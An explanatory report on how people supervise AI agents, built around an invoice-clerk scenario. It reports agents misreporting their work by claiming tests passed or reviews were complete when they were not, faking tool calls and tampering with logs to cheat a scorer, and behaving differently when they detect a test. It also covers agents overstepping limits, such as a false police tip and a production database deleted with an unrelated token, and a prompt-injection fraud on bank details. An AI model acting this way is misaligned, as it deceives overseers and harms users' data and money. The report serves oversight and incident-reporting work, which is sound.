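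The results also depend on who judges the claims. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a language model to decide whether the log supported claims that simple matching rules could not classify. A human reader then checked 99 of these claims and accepted 36 per cent of them, while the model had accepted 67 per cent. In one report, the agent claimed that all tests had passed, although it had only searched through the test files and never run them.

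Because of this disagreement, the researchers drew no conclusion from the model's estimate that 35.3 per cent of all claims lacked support. Yang and colleagues' published results imply that about 21 per cent of the claims they could settle were unfaithful. Both figures come from SWE-chat reports, and much of the gap between them is probably due to different rules for what counts as support.

The studies agree most closely that when agents misreport their work, they overstate what they completed. *AgentSWE* (October 2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build or improve other agents, compared the agents' final reports with the record of their work. The record contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed that the work was complete. It contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. In one of the false reports, GPT-5.6 Sol stated that its final program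 produced the required output, although it had never run that version of the file.

These numbers are small, but they fit Yang and colleagues' cases, which mostly involved overstated success. A clerk with little time should therefore check the claims of success first. If the agent reports that it could not open 17 statements, she can usually believe it.

### What developers have published about newer models

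Developers now measure false reports themselves, and some of their figures look much better. According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, shows that Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of its code in 4.6 per cent of test cases, compared with 65.2 per cent for the older Sonnet 4.6. Yet in OverclaimBench, Fable 5 misled readers in about three-quarters of its incomplete reviews. The two tests use different tasks and counting rules, so neither result refutes the other. But a supervisor can't assume that a low rate for short code summaries also applies to a long review.

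The June card also describes how Mythos 5 behaved in real work inside Anthropic. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) summarises that account, which covers 886 sessions and six recurring kinds of failure. The model skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, adds that when Opus 5 delegates work, it "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them" (quoted by Smyth and colleagues).

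OpenAI gives a similar warning in its card for GPT-5.6. It found that the model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users intended in programming work, though it still did so rarely. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that OpenAI's examples included made-up research results, and that OpenAI advises users in the card to supervise the model's work, particularly on long jobs.

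Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, after the OverclaimBench tests. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says testers found that the new models communicate more clearly than their predecessors, but this does not show whether the models' reports are accurate.

According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, the model also sometimes stops before a long task is done and closes with a list of what remains. This gives the supervisor an honest report of unfinished work. Anthropic suggests adding an instruction to be persistent. Instructions strongly affected concealment in Guo and colleagues' tests, so a deployer that adds this one should check whether the agent then finishes more work or merely reports fewer gaps.

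Models may also behave differently in tests than at work. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that in 43 per cent of the records from an automated audit, Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. cheema criticises Anthropic for not estimating how this changes the model's behaviour. Until someone makes that estimate, developers' honesty figures may be too favourable by an unknown amount.

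### Linking each claim to the log

A deployer can make reports easier to check by linking each claim to its evidence. The software divides the report into separate claims and looks for the log entry that supports each one. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich point out that different kinds of claims need different links. A claim about an action should link to the log entry for that action, while a claim about an outcome should link to the action that verified it. The display should mark any outcome that no action verified.

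For the supplier statements, the clerk might see this.

| Claim | Linked entry | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| "I emailed Dorn about the difference." | Email sent on Tuesday at 10:14 | Supported |
| "Dorn's balance is €312 lower than ours." | Dorn's statement and the ledger, both read on Tuesday | Supported |
| "Dorn has corrected its balance." | None after the email | Not verified |

The last claim could be true. But the agent has not read a new statement from Dorn, so the clerk knows she must look at one herself before closing the matter.

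A link can also lead to real evidence about the wrong thing. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent reported that a new version of a program was "deployed and healthy". The health check had succeeded, but it had tested the previous version, and the new one had not yet started. They therefore recommend that an agent state, with each claim, the exact version it concerns, the conditions of the check and whatever remains unverified. To keep the clerk from mistaking March's result for April's, the agent could write "Dorn's March statement matches our books. I have not seen the April statement."

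Links don't reveal facts that the agent leaves out. In OverclaimBench, 213 of the 622 misleading reports did not explicitly claim a complete review, so there was no such claim to check. Finding such a gap requires a comparison with the original request. The wholesaler's software can compare the list of 60 statements with those the agent opened and display the 17 unopened ones above the report. This requires neither a language model nor the agent's cooperation. It doesn't show whether the agent read the other 43 properly, so the clerk should still open a few of them.

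All of this depends on an accurate log. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation of OpenAI agents that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a test. Some of the agents expected the scoring program to read their records and tried ways of tampering with those records. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. A deployer should therefore store the log where the agent cannot write to it and compare important entries with an outside source, such as the bank's record of a payment.

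### Checking reports automatically

Few supervisors have time to follow every link. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses the model GPT-6 Astra to do this work. FaithDetector takes a complete report and the record of everything the agent did before writing it. It picks out the claims it can check and compares each with the record, guided by the categories of error the researchers had found. It then labels each claim faithful or unfaithful, cites the evidence and explains the label.

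The researchers compared it with the same model simply asked to find unfaithful claims, testing both on 2,356 claims from 409 reports. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| | FaithDetector | Simple request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught | 421 of 484 | 289 of 484 |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged | 42 of 1,872 | 78 of 1,872 |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

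Macro-F1 combines two kinds of mistake. Precision is the share of flagged claims that really are unfaithful (here 90.9 per cent), and recall is the share of unfaithful claims that the detector flags (87.0 per cent). Their combined score is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

which gives 88.9 per cent. The same calculation for faithful claims gives 97.2 per cent, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. A supervisor will care more about recall, since FaithDetector missed 63 unfaithful claims, or about one in eight. Among the claims that it passed, 3.3 per cent were unfaithful, compared with 20.5 per cent of all the claims in the test.

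FaithDetector caught a false report that a list had "infinite scroll", meaning that more entries load as the user scrolls down. The code used a "Load more" button instead. The simple request missed this error. FaithDetector also raised a false alarm about a file that a standard installation command normally creates, because the agent had not confirmed afterwards that the file existed. An invoice agent would set off similar alarms if the detector required proof that each sent email had arrived.

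The test has several weaknesses. It left out claims that the annotators could not settle, which are probably harder for a detector too. The same team wrote the categories, labelled the claims and built the detector, so the labels and the detector may share errors. All the reports were about programming. The study also did not test whether the alarms help people make better decisions.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's lenient model is a reason to test any automatic checker locally before relying on it. The wholesaler could have someone label 100 claims from its own agent's reports without seeing the checker's answers, and then count the disagreements. It should repeat the test when the checker's underlying model changes. Yang and colleagues warn that an agent trained on a detector's verdicts may learn to write false claims that the detector misses instead of true ones.

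### Training models to admit failures

Developers can also try to make the reports more honest. After its o3 model made false claims about its actions, OpenAI trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. Guo and colleagues think this probably explains some of GPT-5's results in their tests. GPT-5 disclosed every time that a document did not exist, but when it could not open a file, it concealed the failure in 62.5 per cent of tasks.

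The later GPT-5.6 models misled readers in 93.6 per cent of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench. Nobody can calculate how much the training helped without comparing these models with versions that did not receive it. But the results suggest that a model can learn to report one kind of failure and still conceal another.

OpenAI has since developed a method, described in *How confessions can keep language models honest*, in which the model gives its main answer and then writes a separate "confession" of what it actually did. Graders judge the main answer on many qualities, including correctness, style and helpfulness, but judge the confession only on honesty. The model's reward increases if it admits that it cheated on a test or ignored an instruction.

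On its alignment blog, OpenAI compares the rewards to an anonymous tip line. A model that cheated keeps its reward for the main answer and earns more for admitting the cheating, so OpenAI hypothesises that training will teach it not to hide the cheating in its confession. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, the researchers used a quarter of the training to have GPT-5 carry out a task and then report whether it had followed OpenAI's safety policy. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, OpenAI found that confessions made the misbehaviour much more visible.

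A model can confess only to what it recognises as a failure, so the model that restated a faulty proof in its correct form might have found nothing to confess. A confession also leaves the main report unchanged. If the invoice agent claims to have checked all 60 statements but confesses that it opened 43, the clerk benefits only if her software displays the confession or corrects the report.

The log records which statements the agent opened, so the wholesaler can use it to measure how complete the agent's confessions are. If the confessions listed every unopened statement in all of 50 reviews, the clerk would have some reason to believe them on similar jobs. She still would not learn from them whether the agent had misread a statement it opened.

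## Sharing incidents and hearing back from supervisors

A supervisor who catches a false report or a wrong payment has learned something that other supervisors of the same agent need to know. For example, if a fraudster tricked the agent into changing a supplier's bank details at one company, a clerk who supervises it at a wholesaler should telephone suppliers before accepting new details. She can know this only if the company told the developer and the developer told her.

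### How a warning travels

Suppose the other company is a plumbing firm whose bookkeeper supervises the agent. On 2 March the agent reads an invoice containing a hidden instruction and replaces a boiler supplier's bank details with the fraudster's.

| Step | At the plumbing firm | What can delay or stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices. | On 20 March the boiler supplier phones to ask for its money. | The payment looked normal, so nobody was looking for a fault. |
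| Someone preserves the records. | The bookkeeper saves the invoice file, the execution log, the agent's memory and its version number. | The software deletes logs after two weeks, or he clears the agent's memory to be safe. |
| The deployer and developer hear of it. | He tells the IT desk, which tells the developer on 23 March. | The IT desk files it as ordinary payment fraud. |
| The developer finds the cause. | It reruns the agent on the saved file and gets the same change. | The firm sent a printout, which does not show the hidden text. |
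| Other supervisors get a warning. | The developer writes to all customers on 27 March, and the wholesaler tells the clerk. | The message stays in the wholesaler's IT department. |
| The bookkeeper learns the outcome. | The developer tells him the cause and what it has changed. | The developer closes the case without a reply, and he doesn't bother to report the next one. |

The developer could have sent a first warning on 23 March, before it knew the cause. This would have been enough for the clerk to act on: "The agent changed a supplier's bank details at one company. We don't yet know why. Until we write again, phone the supplier before you approve any change." The developer could then have explained the hidden text in a second message and told her whether she still needed to phone.

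In 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood a clearance on the approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and narrowly missed a mountain. The crew told the airline, which alerted its own pilots but had no established way to alert other airlines. Six weeks later, the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

### Two months before anyone noticed a false police tip

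Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several cases in which Claude models acted on real websites in ways the company had not intended. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 was carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages during an automated test when it sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved homicide.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the tip |
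|---|---|---|
| 18 July | The model submits the tip. | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic discovers it. | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic notifies the police. | 81 |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report. | 83 |

The dates of discovery and notification come from the police statement reported in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Anthropic wrote in its own report that it shared the finding on 8 October, "as soon as our technical review was complete", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

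Most of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew. Even if the company had phoned the police on the day it found out, they would still have waited 72 days. Investigators could not have acted sooner, because the police website had marked the tip as spam and nobody had forwarded it to them. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they found it in the website's records only after Anthropic told them about it.

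Such events are hard to find in an AI company's records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an earlier search for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of the model's work and found three incidents. In August, while gathering files for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, the company discovered a set of records that the search had missed. This set contained a fourth incident, from January.

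Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. An initial filter picked out 9.2 million (roughly 2 per cent) with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The company found no further cases as serious as the first four, and published this result 19 days before it discovered the police tip. The tip doesn't contradict the result, because Anthropic considers the tip and the related cases much less severe. But a supervisor who hears that a search found nothing more should ask what kinds of cases the search was meant to find.

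Anthropic's instructions for the test also did not forbid the model to submit forms, although they barred it from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal data, buying things or sending anything destructive. A list of forbidden actions covers only the harms its writer thought of. An instruction to submit nothing on sites outside an approved list would have covered this harm, although a model can ignore instructions.

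Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Bot Mutiny also reports that the company moved some evaluations offline or stopped them, began moving its internal agents to centrally managed systems, and built a tool that blocked all the described cases in testing. Anthropic is also changing its training, but acknowledges that training alone is not yet enough.

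Cutting off internet access is the most dependable of these measures because it works even if nobody is watching. The tool's perfect score is weaker evidence because Anthropic already knew which cases the tool had to block. Conrad Stosz of the AI oversight organisation Transluce welcomed the voluntary disclosure but said it showed why independent verification is needed.

Anthropic says it wants to publish such reports more often, in addition to the system cards that accompany new models and the risk reports that appear every three to six months. It withheld the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Public warnings carry that risk, which a deployer can reduce by sending details privately to those who need to act and a general description to everyone else.

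### What PocketOS could have known about its agent's access

In April 2026, the programming agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car-rental businesses. The damage was obvious within a day. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the company's founder, Jer Crane, blames the agent, the hosting company Railway and an industry that markets AI safety faster than it delivers it.

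According to an account on bubbles.town, the agent was doing routine work in a test environment when its login details failed. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It searched for an access token, which works like a password for software, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. The deletion took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to use a pause button, so only something PocketOS had learned beforehand could have helped.

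Some of that knowledge was hard to get. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, which doesn't suggest that it could also delete live data. But ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* reports that every token made with Railway's command-line tool had full permissions. According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, Railway's interface also did not ask for confirmation or check whether a command affected test data or live data.

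Railway kept PocketOS's backups in the same volume as its data and stated in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Botcrawl objects that most customers expect backups to work differently. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. Until it did, PocketOS was left with a three-month-old copy.

A limitation statement about the agent would have contained none of these facts, because they concern the hosting service. A deployer can find them by trying to delete a disposable volume with each token the agent can reach, and then trying to restore the backup somewhere else. If the wholesaler did the same for its invoice agent, it would list every account and file the agent can open, including those the agent has no reason to use.

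Railway afterwards changed its interface to delay deletions. This gives customers time to notice a mistake, but it doesn't restrict what a token permits. ChatAI reports that Railway's users had been asking for tokens with limited permissions for years before the incident, so Railway had early warnings from people who had not yet lost anything.

Crane also asked the agent to explain its actions, and it wrote a detailed admission. Passi and Singh warn that the reasons a model gives afterwards are often inaccurate or incomplete in ways that are hard to detect, yet readers can easily mistake such an admission for an explanation of the cause. An investigator should start from the log and the token's actual permissions, and treat the admission as a list of claims to check.

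### What makes people report

The TWA crash helped bring about the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics report mistakes and near misses to it. NASA removes the names, alerts those who can fix a hazard and publishes lessons in a monthly newsletter.

People have reasons to trust the system. NASA has no power to punish pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration does, but it may not use the reports for enforcement unless they concern an accident or a crime. It also generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days.

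Fear of punishment is only one obstacle to reporting incidents. In *Attitudes and barriers to incident reporting*, Evans and colleagues (2006) surveyed 186 doctors and 587 nurses in six South Australian hospitals. They most often cited lack of feedback as a barrier (58 per cent of the doctors and 62 per cent of the nurses). Near misses were among the events they were least likely to report. Only 43 per cent of the doctors knew how to find a report form, compared with 88 per cent of the nurses.

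A high number of reports can be a good sign. Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, compared medication errors in eight hospital units. Units whose nurses rated their managers' leadership more highly had more recorded errors, and she concluded that people there were more willing to talk about mistakes. If the wholesaler rewarded departments for having few agent incidents, they might report fewer incidents even if just as many occurred.

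These studies were surveys and comparisons in hospitals, so applying their findings to people who supervise agents is an inference. They suggest a simple design for the clerk. A "report" button beside each payment would attach the document, the log and the agent's version, leaving her only a sentence to write. The report would go to someone who does not assess her performance. She would get a reply within a week, with an explanation if nothing will change.

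### What each kind of message should change

The clerk corrects payments all day, and the agent may store some of those corrections in its memory. Storing them there does not inform the developer or a colleague who supervises the same agent at another branch. Someone has to read the reports she sends and decide whether they call for new instructions, a new test or narrower permissions.

| Message | Example | What should follow |
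|---|---|---|
| Correction | She changes a credit that the agent had entered as a bill. | The document joins the test set. If similar corrections accumulate, the wholesaler adds the pattern to the limitation statement. |
| Near-miss report | She stops a payment to new bank details an hour before the bank run. | The agent loses permission to edit bank details while the developer investigates. |
| Question | "If I pause the agent, does that stop payments already at the bank?" | The answer goes into everyone's instructions. |
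| Challenge to a stated limitation | "The notice says I can stop opening foreign credit notes. Three were wrong this week." | The check returns at once, and the wholesaler retests with recent documents. |

Near misses deserve particular attention because they outnumber losses. When the clerk knew her agent well, she caught 16 of its 20 errors a week. A developer that heard only about the other four, which went out as wrong payments, would have a fifth of the evidence.

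The clerk's challenge in the table is better evidence than the agent's earlier test result, so passing that test is not a good reason to dismiss it. The wholesaler's retest had found no errors in 300 foreign credit notes, which suggests a true error rate of at most 1 per cent. At that rate, three or more errors among the week's 40 credit notes would occur less than once in a hundred weeks. The clerk has probably found a real change, or a kind of credit note that the old test documents did not include.

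Corrections are a less reliable guide to how often the agent fails, because the clerk can correct only the documents she opens. If she stops checking partial deliveries, her corrections of them fall to zero while the errors continue. The wholesaler should compare the number of corrections with the number of documents she opened, and have someone else check a random sample.

### Audit rights and misplaced blame

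A deployer often can't investigate an incident alone, since the developer may hold the records. Passi and Singh argue that access to them "should not depend on vendor goodwill after something goes wrong". They want deployers to adopt an agent only if the vendor guarantees access to the relevant logs, allows independent assessment, and accepts clear duties on how long it keeps data and what it must disclose. In the search for Claude's security incidents, which METR took part in, Anthropic found the missing records because it was preparing to show them to somebody else, a small example of why outside access matters.

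Anthropic also published one record from its investigation so that others could build on the analysis. But Anthropic chose what to share, and a customer with audit rights would not have to rely on that choice. The wholesaler's contract could, for example, require the developer to keep logs for a year, hand over those that concern an incident within two working days and let an expert of the wholesaler's choice examine them. A small customer may lack the bargaining power to get such terms, and would then have to keep its own copy of the logs.

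Passi and Singh also recommend defining what counts as an incident before one happens. Their definition includes failures of integrity as well as security breaches, such as unauthorised use of a tool or a result the agent reached by an unacceptable method. The shortcut in the fruit-fly laboratory would count, even though the answer fell within the permitted range. If the definition required financial loss, the clerk would have no reason to report the payment she stopped.

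Someone must also have the power to act on a report. Passi and Singh list the powers an organisation should assign to named people: to halt the agent, revoke its access, demand a rerun, inspect its records, raise a concern with someone senior and contest a result before anyone relies on it. They add that this work needs time, training and staff, and should not be added informally to a full workload. At the wholesaler, the clerk might be able to halt the agent while only the IT desk can revoke its access to the bank, so an agent halted after the desk closes would keep that access until morning.

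Without these powers, a supervisor can become what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest person absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the organisations behind it.

Suppose the hidden-instruction fraud reaches the wholesaler before the warning does. The clerk approves a payment of €9,000, and internal investigators conclude that she should have noticed the new bank details. Her screen showed the supplier's name and the amount, but not that the agent had changed the account that morning, and she had no authority to stop the agent from editing supplier records. Fair investigators would ask what she had been told, what she could see and what she could stop. They would still hold her responsible if the screen had shown the change and she had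 ignored a clear instruction to phone.

Misplaced blame also reduces feedback from supervisors, because a colleague who sees the clerk disciplined will hesitate to report a similar payment. Responsibility is harder to assign when several companies have contributed to a failure. In the PocketOS failure, these included the makers of the model and the programming tool, the hosting company and PocketOS itself. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the "many hands" problem and argue that duties based on disclosure by providers do not adequately address it.

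### Legal duties to report incidents

Several laws require organisations to report serious incidents, but they cover few of the events a supervisor is likely to meet.

| Rule | Who must report | Time limit | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to a national authority | Generally 15 days, but 10 after a death and 2 after serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Depends on the postponed rules for high-risk systems |
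| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, to the EU's AI Office | Without undue delay | Has applied since August 2025 |
| California's frontier AI law (SB 53) | Developers of the largest models, to the state | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | Took effect in January 2026 |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation, Article 33 | Organisations responsible for personal data, to a data protection authority | 72 hours, unless a risk to people is unlikely | In force |

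Once the postponed high-risk rules apply, deployers who identify a serious incident will have to tell the provider immediately and also inform the authorities. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of fundamental rights. California's definition centres on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. The false police tip probably wouldn't fit either definition.

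The data protection rule may matter more to the wholesaler, because it applies whether or not an AI system was involved. It covers accidental loss or destruction of personal data as well as leaks. If the invoice agent deleted the records of self-employed suppliers, the wholesaler might have three days to report the loss.

In the United States, the leaders of several AI companies signed an agreement in September 2026 to police themselves. ABC News reports that President Trump called it "morally binding", which is weaker than a legal duty.

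The fixed time limits run from the moment an organisation becomes aware of an incident. Anthropic notified the police nine days after it discovered the tip, so it would have met a 15-day limit even though the police waited 81 days. These deadlines speed up notification but do little to improve detection, and a company that monitors its agents poorly gets a later deadline. None of the four rules requires anyone to tell the supervisor who first noticed a problem what came of the report.

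## How much supervisors can take in, and how to test it

By summer, the clerk receives limitation statements, change notices, records of what the agent has learned, plans, questions and fraud warnings, on top of the payments she has to approve. Each may be useful, but she may be unable to take them all in. Mitchell and colleagues see a deeper problem than a shortage of time. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising an agent wears down the abilities needed to supervise it.

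The argument has three steps. Supervisors who must approve many actions stop paying attention to them, a problem called approval fatigue. Supervisors who no longer do the work themselves lose the skill to judge it. And if developers train agents on careless approvals, the agents may learn to produce work that is easy to approve. The evidence is good for approval fatigue, mixed for loss of skill and thin for the effect on training.

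### Approval fatigue

The largest experiment, reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code, which asked for their permission as it worked. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

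The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but even early on, about five in six testers approved the command, so most of the failures must have had another cause. A mistake in the test environment had no consequences for the testers, and people may read more carefully when their own files are at risk. Anthropic also used the result to justify replacing these requests with an automated check.

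In ordinary use, people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. A third of those 107 said they had become less careful over time, and a fifth said they approved requests by default. Almost half believed they read requests carefully.

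*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and attributes 105 of them partly to weak review by the user. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the agent's request for approval gave too little information to judge (some reports belong to both groups). For example, a request to run setup.py looks routine but doesn't show what the code will do.

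### Loss of skill

The best-known field evidence on skill comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found only one study that directly measured doctors' skills after they had worked with AI. In that study, 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres examined patients' bowels for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of examinations before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without AI afterwards.

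The study compared two three-month periods and did not assign anyone at random. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists further objections. The patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, and the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking. Other measures, such as the detection of advanced growths, did not fall significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had lost skill.

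Randomised experiments on learning with AI have produced conflicting results. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) reports on one in which 52 developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those who had AI help scored about 50 per cent on a later quiz, compared with 67 per cent for the others. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial of 211 people in which those who had earlier had an AI assistant did better on an unaided test, and most of the gain remained a week later. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) also found no harm to performance after the assistant was removed.

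How people use the help may explain part of the disagreement. In the trial with 211 people, those who had the assistant explain concepts gained the most, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had it. In other trials, with 1,222 people in total, the harm was mostly among participants who asked for solutions instead of hints. But people chose how to use the AI, so weaker learners may have asked for more solutions.

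Most of these experiments tested whether people learn a new skill over hours or days. The clerk already knows how to read an invoice, but she might lose that skill over years of not using it. Nobody has yet followed supervisors of agents long enough to measure this.

### Training on careless approvals

Mitchell and colleagues describe a "potential" feedback loop in training. In this loop, a tired supervisor approves a plan because it reads smoothly, and the developer counts the approval as a success. The next version of the agent then writes plans that read even more smoothly, and the supervisor examines them even less. Mitchell and colleagues give no example of a deployed agent that has gone through this cycle.

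A simpler version does not require training the model. In Shukla and colleagues' tests, their programming agent Hedwig treated an approval rate of 90 per cent or more as a preference for fewer check-ins. The average Claude Code user would pass that threshold whether or not they read what they were approving. Salerno and colleagues advise designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may reflect fatigue.

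### Will people adapt, or better tools suffice?

Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections, including that people will learn to work with agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorise, often while a long plan is still running. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adapt. Their reply is plausible, but much of their evidence is users' own accounts of losing concentration.

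Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with the other main objection, that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. But they point out that supervisors need attention and judgement to use an explanation, and these are the abilities at risk. Supervisors also need breaks and a reasonable workload, which better software can't provide.

Anthropic's automated check is a stronger challenge because it doesn't depend on the supervisor's attention. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89 per cent). The testers had refused only 6 of the 116 that it let through, so adding human approval to the check would have added little protection. Anthropic made the check the default for most Claude Code subscribers in August 2026, but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. The supervisor then makes fewer but harder decisions, which require the skill that Mitchell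 and colleagues expect to fade.

### How developers supervise coding agents

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they supervise AI agents. The developers set limits before giving the agent a task, planned with it, watched it work and reviewed the result. They rarely watched in real time, perhaps because they had divided the work into small tasks that the agent finished quickly. They used four shortcuts when reviewing the results.

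| Shortcut | Why it can fail |
|---|---|
| If the plan is good, the work is good. | Coding agents left out more than a quarter of their planned steps in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study. |
| If the tests pass, the code is correct. | The tests may not cover the requirement that the agent got wrong. |
| A quick look will reveal any problem. | Many errors look plausible, such as labels that are one video frame out. |
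| In an unfamiliar area, the agent probably knows best. | The supervisor has no knowledge to check it against. |

One developer ran the same request through two agents and was more confident when they agreed. But two agents can make the same mistake. For example, the three models' forecasts mostly agreed and were mostly wrong.

Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked at the same technology company as the researchers, and the interviews took place in July and August 2025. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, because nobody can read everything an agent produces. Their interviews could not show how many errors the shortcuts let through.

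In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with an agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 attempts, although the instructions had warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

In one task, for example, the agent had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but a participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would see a nonzero balance.

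In 65 of the 71 attempts, participants did some checking beyond the automatic checks, but only 40 attempts included a check aimed at a particular requirement. Thirty-five attempts produced evidence of the defect, and in five of those the participant did not recognise what it meant. In 79 per cent of the misses, participants rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Skill in programming mattered more than experience with agents. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, while frequent users of agents did no better than others. The beginner group had only six members and the advanced group only seven, but the result supports Mitchell and colleagues' concern about preserving knowledge of the work itself.

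Developers also share supervision with other agents. For *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 developers at work and then analysed 102 Reddit threads. Some developers had one agent review another's code for security and a third look for missing tests. Others let agents remove the obvious mistakes, then reviewed what was left themselves. They made small corrections themselves because explaining a change would have taken longer than making it. They also did some of the difficult work by hand to preserve their understanding.

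Similarly, the clerk could have software compare quantities and totals while she judges the cases that depend on what happened in the warehouse. Park and colleagues described what developers do but did not test which arrangement catches the most errors.

### Interrupt, batch or record

A deployer can protect supervisors' attention by deciding in advance how each kind of message reaches them. Hedwig, for example, stops and asks before taking the riskiest actions. It takes medium-risk actions without asking but lists them for later review, and it reports the rest only in a summary of the session.

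The route should depend on how much harm a mistake could do, whether anyone could undo it in time, and how familiar the situation is. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) uses fixed rules to block the most dangerous actions and allow the safest, then sorts the rest by impact and reversibility. Novelty matters because a deployer has no measured error rate for situations the agent has not encountered.

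| Route | When to use it | In the accounts department |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupt | A mistake would be serious and hard to undo, or the situation is new. | The agent wants to make a same-day payment to a supplier that the wholesaler has never paid before. |
| Batch | A mistake would matter, but there is time to correct it. | The week's 80 partial deliveries wait for Friday's bank run. The clerk reviews them together on Thursday. |
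| Record | A mistake would do little harm and is easy to correct. | The agent files an ordinary domestic invoice. |

Approving all 1,000 documents a week at 20 seconds each would take the clerk more than five and a half hours. Reviewing 80 partial deliveries for a minute each and answering ten interruptions of three minutes each would take less than two hours. The software should block some actions, such as changing a supplier's bank details, without sending her a request.

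The routes have to change when the agent changes. After a model update, the wholesaler could move every document type it has not retested from "record" to "batch". When the escalation rule makes the agent ask about a single case, the clerk's answer can also show that the whole document type belongs on a different route.

Batches are also risky, because a supervisor may approve a list of 80 items with one careless click. Mitchell and colleagues suggest presenting a complete unit of work with the changes marked, so that the supervisor can compare related actions. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans they see but only 3 per cent of the permission requests, so people may engage more with larger and less frequent decisions. But a plan also contains more to disagree with, which could explain some of the difference. Nobody has tested batches against single requests in accounts work.

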